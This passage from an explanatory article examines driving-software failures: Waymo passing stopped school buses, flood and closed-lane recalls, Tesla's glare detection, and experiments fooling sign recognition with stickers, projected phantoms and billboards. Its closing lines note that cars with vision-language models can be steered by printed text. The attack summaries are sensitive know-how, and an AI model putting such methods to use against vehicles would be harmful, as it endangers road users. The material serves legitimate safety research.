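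Austin police reported a similar problem, in which Waymo cars drove around officers who were directing traffic and disregarded their directions when the light was green. This could be another case of wrong priorities, with the software giving the green light priority over the officer. But Waymo responded that it had made progress in understanding gestures, which suggests that its software had also struggled to interpret the officers' gestures.

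### Two cars, seven buses and a wrong answer

In early December Hafezizadeh offered Waymo his buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars, the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers, and the session lasted four hours. In The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, a Waymo spokesperson said the session was for collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that Waymo also had doubts about the cars' perception, since it would have had little need for more examples of flashing lights if the only remaining problem had been how the cars ranked two goals.

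Hafezizadeh said another two or three violations followed the session. On 19 December a car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it near a school bus. The district had by then counted at least 22 violations, and its total reached 24 by mid-January. Waymo was still reviewing the data from the session, and recordings can't improve a network until engineers train it on them, so the later violations don't show that the session was useless. But four hours with staged buses is a narrow sample of real morning traffic.

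The violation on 12 January 2026 has the fullest public account. On a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, which has two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. According to the NTSB, an unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. While it waited, four human drivers passed the bus. When a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No" to the car's question about active signals, the car drove on, and so did the driver behind it.

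The car's first response was correct, and better than that of the people around it, and the question it sent was also the right one. The software may have sent the question because its confidence was low, but Waymo may also have made the prompt a routine step before a car passes any school bus, in which case it reveals little about what the software had recognised. In December, NHTSA had asked Waymo what role remote workers play and what criteria they or the software use to decide that a car may go.

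The simple model shows why the November fix could not have prevented this. The fix adds a large penalty for driving on when the bus's signals are active, but the penalty no longer applies once a worker tells the car that they are not. The fix therefore removed one way to fail but made the car depend heavily on knowing whether the signals were active, which the worker got wrong. A safer design might keep the car stopped for as long as its own cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the worker answers. The NTSB's preliminary findings, published in March 2026, did not explain the worker's mistake, and the agency had not yet determined the probable cause.

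### The recall query

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, The Straits Times reported, and replaces the original investigation. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the whole fleet had the software fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), citing the agency's filing, notes that the total number of incidents is confidential.

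A majority after the update is surprising given the public counts. The two school districts had recorded 25 violations by the time the update was complete and only about eight more by the end of January. If NHTSA included all 25, it must know of at least 26 later violations, most of which would be missing from the districts' counts up to January. NHTSA may instead have counted differently, since its summary lists only eight citations from Austin.

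The fix probably helped, but it clearly didn't end the violations. Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that doesn't mean the cars got worse, because NHTSA was comparing nearly a year after the fix with a much shorter period of frequent violations before it. Austin averaged 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November. It recorded five in the roughly eight weeks after 17 November, or about 0.6 a week, though school holidays account for part of that drop.

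Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is fairly good evidence of improvement in Austin, even with a summer holiday in between, because all 519 of the district's buses have cameras. It is much weaker evidence for places where nobody checks the footage, since even Austin found its first violations only by reviewing old video.

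### Are the cars better than human drivers?

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that he was confident the cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) cites a survey-based estimate that US drivers, who often break this law, illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street had human drivers. Between August and early December 2025, Austin ISD mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations and counted about 20 violations by Waymo cars.

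These totals don't show whether Waymo's cars are more or less likely than human drivers to pass a stopped school bus, because Austin has many more human drivers than robotaxis. Nineteen violations against 6,700 citations is about one in 350, so Waymo's cars did better than average only if they made up more than one in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped bus, a figure needed for this comparison. Peña has said only that the fleet handles "thousands" of such encounters a week across the country.

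The evidence on crashes is much stronger, and it favours Waymo. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports the company's own figures, which show 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance records covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with newer cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

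The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organisation, independently compared robotaxi crashes with human drivers' crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used federal reports for the robotaxis and state databases for the human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million miles, while human drivers in the same places would have had about 200. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for these crashes and 81% lower for injury crashes.

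This study's data end in December 2024, eight months before the release that Waymo blames for the school-bus defect. Waymo's results also varied widely by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where most of the known bus violations took place. The Austin sample was small, so the 4% increase may be due to chance, but the study doesn't show that the cars were safer there.

Empty robotaxis also distort comparisons of injuries, because they have no passengers to hurt. The car was empty in 52% of the driverless crashes that Jang (2026) examined in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the apparent gap between robotaxis and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure someone. It may also explain some of the 81% in the IIHS study. Other results do not depend on whether the car has passengers. In the more serious rear-end crashes,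 Jang found that driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind, while human drivers hit the vehicle in front as often as they were hit from behind.

The IIHS study's lead author, Eric Teoh, said in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) that the cars are safer because they don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as IIHS knows, don't speed. Those advantages don't help when a car follows the wrong rule beside a school bus.

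### Why both records can be true

Crash rates and rule violations measure different things. The chance of hitting a child at a bus stop is the product of three probabilities:

The probability that a robotaxi hits a child near a stopped school bus is the product of three probabilities: that the car passes the bus, that a child is in its path if it passes, and that the car fails to stop if a child is in its path.

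The software defect made Waymo's cars more likely to pass stopped school buses. Waymo's low crash rate is due in large part to its cars' ability to detect and avoid people, and the company noted in its recall report that the sensors for this kept working while the cars drove past the buses. A fleet can therefore break the school-bus law repeatedly and still have very few crashes.

The violations were also about as common as the crashes in the IIHS study. Waymo's fleet covered roughly 26 million miles in the 13 weeks before Austin's letter of 20 November. Austin's 19 violations and Atlanta's six come to about one per million miles, compared with 1.3 police-reportable crashes per million in the IIHS data. The true rate of violations was probably higher, because these counts cover only two school districts. None of the violations ended in a collision, so they don't appear in the crash statistics.

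Nobody was hurt, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. By the end of January the two districts had recorded about 33 passes without a collision. When an event has not happened in n independent trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, which here is 3/33, or 9%. The record is therefore consistent with a risk as high as one collision in every 11 passes, although the real figure is very likely much lower.

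The August release gave every car in the fleet the same fault, though an update can also correct all of them within days. The human drivers who pass school buses in Austin make separate mistakes, and Hafezizadeh said that fewer of them now reoffend. A fine does not change how a robotaxi drives until engineers change the software.

The law requires drivers to wait for a stopped school bus because braking can come too late. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. No school bus appears to have been involved, but a bus can hide a child as well as an SUV can, and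 even a car that brakes faster than a person may not stop in time.

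## Flooded roads, closed lanes and sun glare: driving failures in uncommon conditions

Deep water across a road and sun shining straight into a camera are harder cases for a driving system than stop signs and school buses, because they are less common and rarely look the same twice. Failures in these conditions are closer to true distribution shift. Stop signs and school buses are everyday sights, so a shortage of examples is a poor explanation for the failures around them.

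### Water on a 40 mph road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of road during heavy rain, and the flood carried it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). In Waymo's account, given in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reported that the car entered the water at roughly 40 mph, but Waymo's account gives 40 mph as the road's speed limit.

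The car therefore distinguished the water from dry road. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, and a network that had learned only to associate water with lower speeds would have behaved the same way. Its representation of a flood would be superficial, since it omits that deep water can carry a car away.

But Waymo limited the defect to "higher speed roadways", which points towards planning. The speed limit doesn't affect how deep the water is, but it does affect how dangerous it is to stop, because the traffic behind may hit a car that stops on a fast road. As an invented example, suppose the software estimates a 10% chance that the water is too deep, and the penalty for entering deep water is 100. Driving on then has an expected penalty of 10. If the penalty for stopping is 2 on a residential street and 15 on a fast road, the planner stops on the residential street but drives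 into the water on the fast road. This explanation remains a guess, because Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank.

On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA required it to file an amended report describing that remedy in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

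Later that month, online videos showed two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. According to the Dallas Observer, Waymo paused service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, although it had previously believed it could fix the software without doing so.

In San Francisco in November, the cars caused trouble by stopping. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one that stopped in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went around it, so the water was evidently shallow enough for them. Some of the cars may have broken down, since CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another as disabled. If the software stopped them, Waymo had replaced the error of driving into deep water with that of stopping in shallow water. Engineers can make a car more cautious by lowering the estimated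 risk at which it stops, but they can reduce both errors at once only by improving its estimate of the depth.

Waymo suspended the service that day, 18 November, and again on 23 November, this time before a forecast storm. It wrote in a blog post that operating responsibly "means knowing when to stay off the roads", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

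### Cones, closed ramps and a dim traffic light

Waymo's next recall covers 3,871 vehicles and concerns freeway construction zones. Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026): the cars sometimes failed to recognise a zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

These faults need different fixes. If the software fails to recognise the zone, the planner treats the closed lane as open, and no change to its priorities will keep the car out, so engineers would need to improve perception. If the software recognises the zone, the planner may still steer the car into it, perhaps to avoid a vehicle it predicts will cut in. Engineers could then raise the penalty for entering a closed lane, much as Waymo did for passing a stopped school bus.

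In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks on two days in April. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off the neighbouring lane. Waymo joins the two causes with "and/or" for these seven, so it is unclear which applied to each car.

The gap between two traffic cones is usually wide enough for a car. A system that encodes cones as separate obstacles will find a path between them, while a person sees a line of cones and understands that the lane is closed. If that is why a car entered a closed lane, it would be a good example of a shallow representation. But a planner that had the lane marked as closed could have chosen the same path to avoid something else.

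A passenger's account also leaves it unclear whether the software failed to recognise a construction zone or recognised it and didn't slow down. Elliot Slade, who rode through one in May, recalled signs, lights and police in the distance and said that the car sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Speeding up suggests that the software took the lane for open road. However, Waymo's remedy included slowing the car when it detects a possible construction zone, so the older software may not have slowed even in zones it recognised.

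The June update also improved recognition and changed the priorities. Waymo added better advance information about planned closures and more scope for remote assistance, and its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. However, Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway service everywhere. Its second closed-lane recall, filed on 19 November for 4,488 vehicles, has no final remedy yet. We would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly to judge whether the June update helped at all.

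Waymo filed another recall the same day, after a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A human driver would assume the officer was still there.

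Waymo also cited poor visibility after one of its cars drove through a red light into moving traffic on Irving Boulevard in Dallas in May 2026. Nobody was hurt. The company told FOX 4, in *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*, that the light was "heavily dimmed" from the right-turn lane. This is plausible, because many traffic lights have hoods that restrict the view from the side, and a person in that lane might have had trouble too. But a driver who can't make out a light has other cues, such as the traffic crossing in front, and would normally hesitate. The witness who filmed the car said it kept edging forward as if to turn before it drove out. Its software may have been uncertain about the light or wrongly concluded that the car could go.

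### Knowing when the cameras cannot see

A driving system needs to distinguish a clear view of an empty road from a view too poor to show whether the road is empty. When a camera points at a low sun, the network still processes the image, but if the glare has washed out the car in front, the network's output may lack that car. Degradation detection software estimates how clear the cameras' view is, so that the system can warn the driver or hand back control when the view is too poor.

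A short calculation shows why this estimate is so important. Suppose there is a car ahead 30% of the time, and the software never reports a car that isn't there. In clear weather it misses one car in a thousand, and in strong glare it misses half. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a car is there when the software has detected none is

clear weather: (0.3 × 0.001) / (0.3 × 0.001 + 0.7) ≈ 0.0004

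strong glare: (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18.

An output of "no car ahead" is almost always right in clear weather but wrong more than one time in six in glare. A planner with no information about the glare will drive at the same speed in both conditions.

Tesla's cars depend more than Waymo's on detecting when their cameras are impaired, because they have no lidar or radar to compare with the cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced a degradation detection system at the same time. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility, and closed its first stage in March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document closing that stage, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software failed to detect that conditions had impaired its view,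 or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes, and in each one the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an improved detector in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It also said in April 2025 that "direct photon counting", a way of using the cameras, eliminates the problem with glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released this or which cars had it.

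Failures in glare are partly due to the limits of the sensor. If the image contains no trace of the car ahead, no representation can recover it, and low sun dazzles people too. The failure to notice the glare is more revealing, because people can tell when a picture is washed out. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training data for two versions of the detector. Distribution shift would be a good explanation if there were very few, but if there were many, the fault may lie in the threshold for raising an alert.

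That threshold is hard to set because a detector that reacts to every flash of sunlight will make the car brake unnecessarily and lead drivers to ignore its warnings, while a less sensitive one will miss more dangerous cases. NHTSA asked Tesla what it had done to reduce false braking, and whether this had caused the software to miss more real hazards. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

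The investigation is now an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall, and covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August.

### Why rare situations are hard to learn

Suppose a car meets a flooded road once in every million miles. A company with 100 million miles of recordings then has 100 examples. If floods can happen by day or night, with or without rain, on three kinds of road and at four depths, there are 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 48 combinations, with an average of about two examples each. If the examples fall at random and every combination is equally likely, the chance that a given one never appears is e^(−100/48), or about 12%, so roughly six of the 48 will be missing. Adding a feature with ten variants, such as the layout of the road, makes 480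 combinations, of which about 81% will be missing.

Driving more miles helps only slowly. The company would need to drive 4.8 billion miles to collect 100 examples of each of the original 48 combinations. That would take 46 years at the two million miles a week that Waymo's fleet was covering in autumn 2025. Yet the same fleet would encounter a flood about twice a week, often enough for its mistakes to be reported in the news.

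The training objective adds to the difficulty because it rewards a low average error. At 30 mph, a million miles takes about 120 million seconds. A ten-second encounter with a flood is one part in 12 million of that time, so handling it badly barely raises the average error. Engineers can give rare recordings more weight, as they can with full stops at stop signs, but a network trained heavily on 100 floods may learn the peculiarities of those 100.

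Tesla has argued that the size of its fleet solves this problem. In one of the public statements that NHTSA has asked it to justify, the company wrote that its cars cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". At that rate the fleet drives about 206 million miles a day and would meet our flood about 200 times. This is an advantage, but Tesla still has to find those moments among all the others. Software that fails to detect glare can't flag the recording as an example of glare, though a sudden intervention by the driver might. NHTSA found that limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented the company from identifying even crashes consistently.

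Companies can also create examples of uncommon conditions. Before Waymo opened its freeway service to the public, it tested on closed courses and simulated roads as well as public roads, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The closed-lane incidents suggest that these tests missed some kinds of lane closure.

People need far fewer examples because they also use knowledge from outside driving. A learner who has never seen a flooded road has probably waded into a river and felt the current pull. This knowledge doesn't always prevent mistakes, and many people still drive into floodwater.

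Rarity explains the failures on flooded roads well, but it explains some of the others less well. Neel Bhatt, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told FOX 4, when asked about the Dallas incident, that such systems work poorly in scenarios missing from their data. However, the data contain huge numbers of red lights, and only the dimming was unusual. Roadworks are common in any large city, and NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common.

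### Retraining, restricting or staying away

A company can respond to such failures by training the network further, adding a hand-written restriction, or keeping its cars away from situations where they occur.

| Remedy | Example | What it depends on | What success would show about the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training | Teaching the network to recognise more kinds of lane closure | Carrying the lesson over to closures that weren't in the new data | It has learned something of the concept, if the test closures are unfamiliar |
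| Hand-written restriction | A rule to slow down wherever a construction zone is likely | Detecting the zone | It can detect the zone |
| Not driving there | Waymo's pauses before storms and its withdrawal from freeways | People or forecasts identifying the danger in advance | Nothing |

Waymo's June update seems to have combined the first two, though the company didn't disclose which parts it trained and which it wrote by hand. The later incidents suggest that the cars still lacked a dependable response to closed lanes. The failures could reflect poor recognition of unfamiliar closures or, again, the wrong priorities.

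Avoiding dangerous conditions is often the safest choice, and people do it too when they cancel a trip because of a storm. But a driver who cancels has usually understood the danger, while a robotaxi kept in the depot may still have software that would drive into the water. Avoidance also works only where someone has foreseen the problem. Waymo's first flood restrictions applied to faster roads at risky times, and within about a month its cars were standing in water in Atlanta.

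Withdrawing the cars also stops the collection of new examples. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which partly avoids this loss. California will keep its ban until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. A convincing demonstration would include closures with layouts that were not in the network's training data.

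## Stop signs altered with stickers or shown in the wrong place: what experiments found

Researchers can test which cues driving software relies on by changing only the sign and keeping the road the same. They have done this since 2017, mostly with stop signs, and have produced two opposite errors: missing a real stop sign that has stickers on it, and stopping for a picture of one.

### The sticker experiment

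Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers resembled graffiti, so most people would have seen only a vandalised stop sign. The researchers had full access to the networks they wanted to fool.

The experiments used two classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. One was trained on 17 common US road signs and labelled 91% of its test pictures correctly. The other was trained on German road signs, with the German stop signs replaced by US ones, and labelled 95.7% correctly.

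The researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The US classifier labelled the sign a 45 mph speed limit in every photo, though it always recognised the same sign without stickers. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. The German classifier labelled the sign a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames from the car.

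The US classifier's confidence scores, unlike its labels, show that it still had evidence for a stop sign. "Stop" was its second choice in 13 of the 15 stationary tests. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, it gave the speed limit 37% and the stop sign 31%, so the stickers had added only slightly stronger evidence for the wrong sign. A person would not mistake the altered sign for a speed limit, because its eight sides and most of the word "stop" are still visible. The network evidently gave those cues less weight than a person does.

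### Why small changes can add up

A network combines evidence from thousands of pixel values, so many small changes can have a large total effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) set out this argument for a linear score, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size that Eykholt's classifiers received, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Let the values run from 0 to 1 and let the weights have a mean size of 0.01. Now shift every value by 0.03, choosing up or down so that each shift lowers the score. A person would barely notice, but the score falls by

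3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.92.

If the classifier answers "stop sign" whenever the score is above zero, a sign that scored 0.5 now scores −0.42.

The effect depends heavily on the direction of the shifts. If each value moves up or down at random, most of the shifts cancel and the score typically changes by only about 0.03 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017, which is 55 times less. A classifier can therefore work well despite camera noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern that someone has designed to fool it.

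Stickers change fewer values by larger amounts. If they cover a tenth of the picture and shift each value there by 0.3, the total is again 0.92.

Real networks are not linear, although they can behave almost linearly over small changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the original picture and its altered version fall in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the alteration than in random directions. The sum is still a good way to see how small changes can matter, but it does not accurately describe what happens inside a trained network or explain why training gives weight to such faint patterns.

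### Features that predict well but that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the faint patterns are real regularities in the data. In their account a feature is any number f(x) computed from a picture x, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

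E[y · f(x)] > 0,

which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if it stays useful after someone has made the most damaging small change to each picture. Some features are useful without being robust. They predict the class of ordinary pictures, but a change that people can't see can reverse them. Training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use such a feature as readily as it uses a tail or a pair of ears.

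To test this, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They took a picture of a dog, for example, altered it slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, so that to a person it looked badly mislabelled. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

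The new network scored 63.3%. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, it should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing. In a harsher version, every picture from a class received the same wrong label; for example, all the dogs were labelled as cats. A network that relied on what people see would have learned to label dogs as cats and failed the test almost completely. The new network scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training.

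This is strong evidence that some invisible patterns carry real information about the class, though Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't work this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one particular trained network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that some of the invisible patterns are entangled with features that people recognise.

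Such features also work on new pictures, so a network that uses them is not simply memorising accidents of its training set. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use them too if we could see them. Perhaps we would for animals, but road signs are different because people decided what a stop sign is and chose its shape, colour and word so that drivers could see them. A pattern that no driver can see may correlate with stop signs in photographs, but it is not part of what makes something a stop sign.

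### Detectors and moving cameras

Eykholt's team cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a wide scene and receives many different views of it as the car approaches.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that these differences would defeat most altered signs. They printed stop signs on paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, the detector YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by one common method. At a metre and a half, it found 28% and 27%, so the alteration had almost no effect. This supports their argument less than it seems to, because the detector missed most of the unaltered signs at that distance too. Another set of altered signs, designed against a classifier, worked better from further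 away.

In the same experiment, YOLO found 30% of the stop signs in the researchers' full photographs but only 11% after they cropped the photographs to the signs. It was apparently using the surroundings, as many image recognisers do.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, then ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the Eykholt team's pictures and videos. Both detected the stickered signs about as well as clean ones. A detector rarely centres its box exactly on an object, so a pattern designed for a neatly cropped sign reaches the network shifted and rescaled.

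Two months later, however, Eykholt's team reported in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) that YOLO detected a sign with new stickers only from close up, probably too late for a car to brake. In the fuller tests of *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), YOLO missed stickered signs in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. The sceptics Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) also fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, although they needed large changes to the sign. The attack is harder when the viewpoint changes, but still possible.

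### Tests on commercial cars

These experiments all used research networks. An early road test, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system. To find out how general such results are, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four unnamed cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from best-selling US brands. One could recognise only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both.

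The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Irvine, recreated three published sticker attacks, including Eykholt's. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two research networks. They tested 30 combinations of attack, network, car and sign. The stickers had no effect in 28 of these and worked in all three runs of the other two, both of which involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original researchers had averaged 51.6% when they tried their attacks on networks they hadn't designed them for. The attack with the highest original rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

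Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory and responded as if it were still there after it was hidden. They showed the sign to a stationary car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot.

If a car remembers the signs it detects, an alteration meant to hide a real sign must work every time the car could detect it, while one meant to produce a false sign needs to work only once. If an alteration works with probability p in each of ten independent looks, it hides a real sign with probability p¹⁰ and produces a false sign with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

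| Chance of success in one look | Chance of hiding a real sign | Chance of producing a false sign |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost 0 | 40% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 85% | 20% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

The third row is close to the 84.8% that Eykholt's team measured from a moving car. A sticker that fools the network in most frames would therefore usually fail against a car that stores the signs it has detected. Successive frames resemble each other, so the car's chances to detect a sign are not independent, and hiding one is easier than the table suggests. Memory still has a large effect. When Wang and colleagues accounted for it, some attacks with apparent success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

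Memory cannot be the whole reason the stickers failed, because the car they fooled had a memory and the only car without one recognised every stickered stop sign. Stickers designed for one network often don't work on another, which is a simpler explanation for most of the failures. The tests were also limited to three runs per combination, at 5 mph, on a sunny rooftop car park.

A car's resistance to altered or misplaced stop signs doesn't clearly show what its network has learned. The car's memory can correct momentary errors without improving the network's representation of a stop sign. A map can help in a similar way. According to the *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* page of Tesla's owner's manual, the feature uses GPS data as well as cameras.

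### Stopping for signs that do not apply

False signs can fool driver-assistance systems without a carefully designed pattern. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, projected the image of a pedestrian onto a road, and a Tesla Model X braked for it. The Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns drivers, issued false notifications in response to projected road signs. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021) reports that it did so even when the projector was on a drone. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes printed advertisements with sign-like shapes that such systems detect and drivers overlook.

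In a campus road test described in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into half a second of a McDonald's advertisement and played it on a 42-inch television. A Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* reported that the researchers left an early demonstration with projected stop signs out of their paper because Tesla's stop-sign recognition was still experimental when they began the work.

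The Tesla also had sensors that measure depth, which a projected pedestrian lacks, but the car acted on the camera image. Nassi and colleagues suspect this was a deliberate "better safe than sorry" policy. Depth helps less with stop signs, because a real one is a flat plate. The sign's location and what it is attached to are more useful cues. The group trained four small networks to assess an object's light, context, surface and depth from the camera image alone. Together, the networks separated phantoms from real objects almost perfectly in the group's tests, so the image contained the necessary information even though the car hadn't used it.

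Similar errors happen by accident. In April 2021 a Tesla owner, Andy Weedman, found that his Model 3 kept braking on a stretch of road with no stop sign. With Autopilot on, it slowed from 35 mph to a full stop, according to Futurism. The car was reacting to a picture of a stop sign on a billboard that reminded drivers to stop for school buses, as Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* explains. In 2020 another Tesla slowed for a Burger King sign on a 40 mph road, then carried on, Business Insider reported. The software seems to have briefly mistaken the round red sign for a stop sign, then corrected the error as the car got closer. In the billboard case, the software was right that the image showed a stop sign but wrongly treated it as applying to the road.

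A Waymo robotaxi stopped when Jason Carr, who makes videos in Arizona, stepped out from behind parked cars in a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it, Carscoops reported. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) lists the case among AI incidents. Viewers objected that the robotaxi may have stopped because a man was walking into the road. Carr tried again from the pavement, and it still stopped. At night it stopped only some of the time, perhaps because cotton reflects headlights less well than a real sign. The pavement test was a sensible control, though a better one would have included a plain shirt.

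Carr suggested that the car had mistaken him for a road worker holding a sign. This is plausible, because a driving system has to obey some stop signs that aren't on posts. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, pointed out in a 2020 talk that construction workers wave stop signs and school buses carry them, according to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*. A car that responded only to signs on posts would have ignored Carr's shirt, but it would also have ignored the school bus stop arms that Waymo's cars were passing in Austin.

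Missing a real sign is also worse than stopping needlessly. If it is 50 times as bad, the car should stop whenever the chance that a sign is real exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. A car may therefore stop for a sign on a T-shirt even if its software rates the sign as probably not real. This is a weaker defence of stopping for a billboard that the car passes every day, and a sudden stop at 35 mph can also be dangerous.

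### Systems that follow printed text

Some newer driving systems include a vision-language model, which can read an unfamiliar sign and reason about it in words. This should help with a handwritten warning about a flooded road, but it also lets people influence the car with printed signs.

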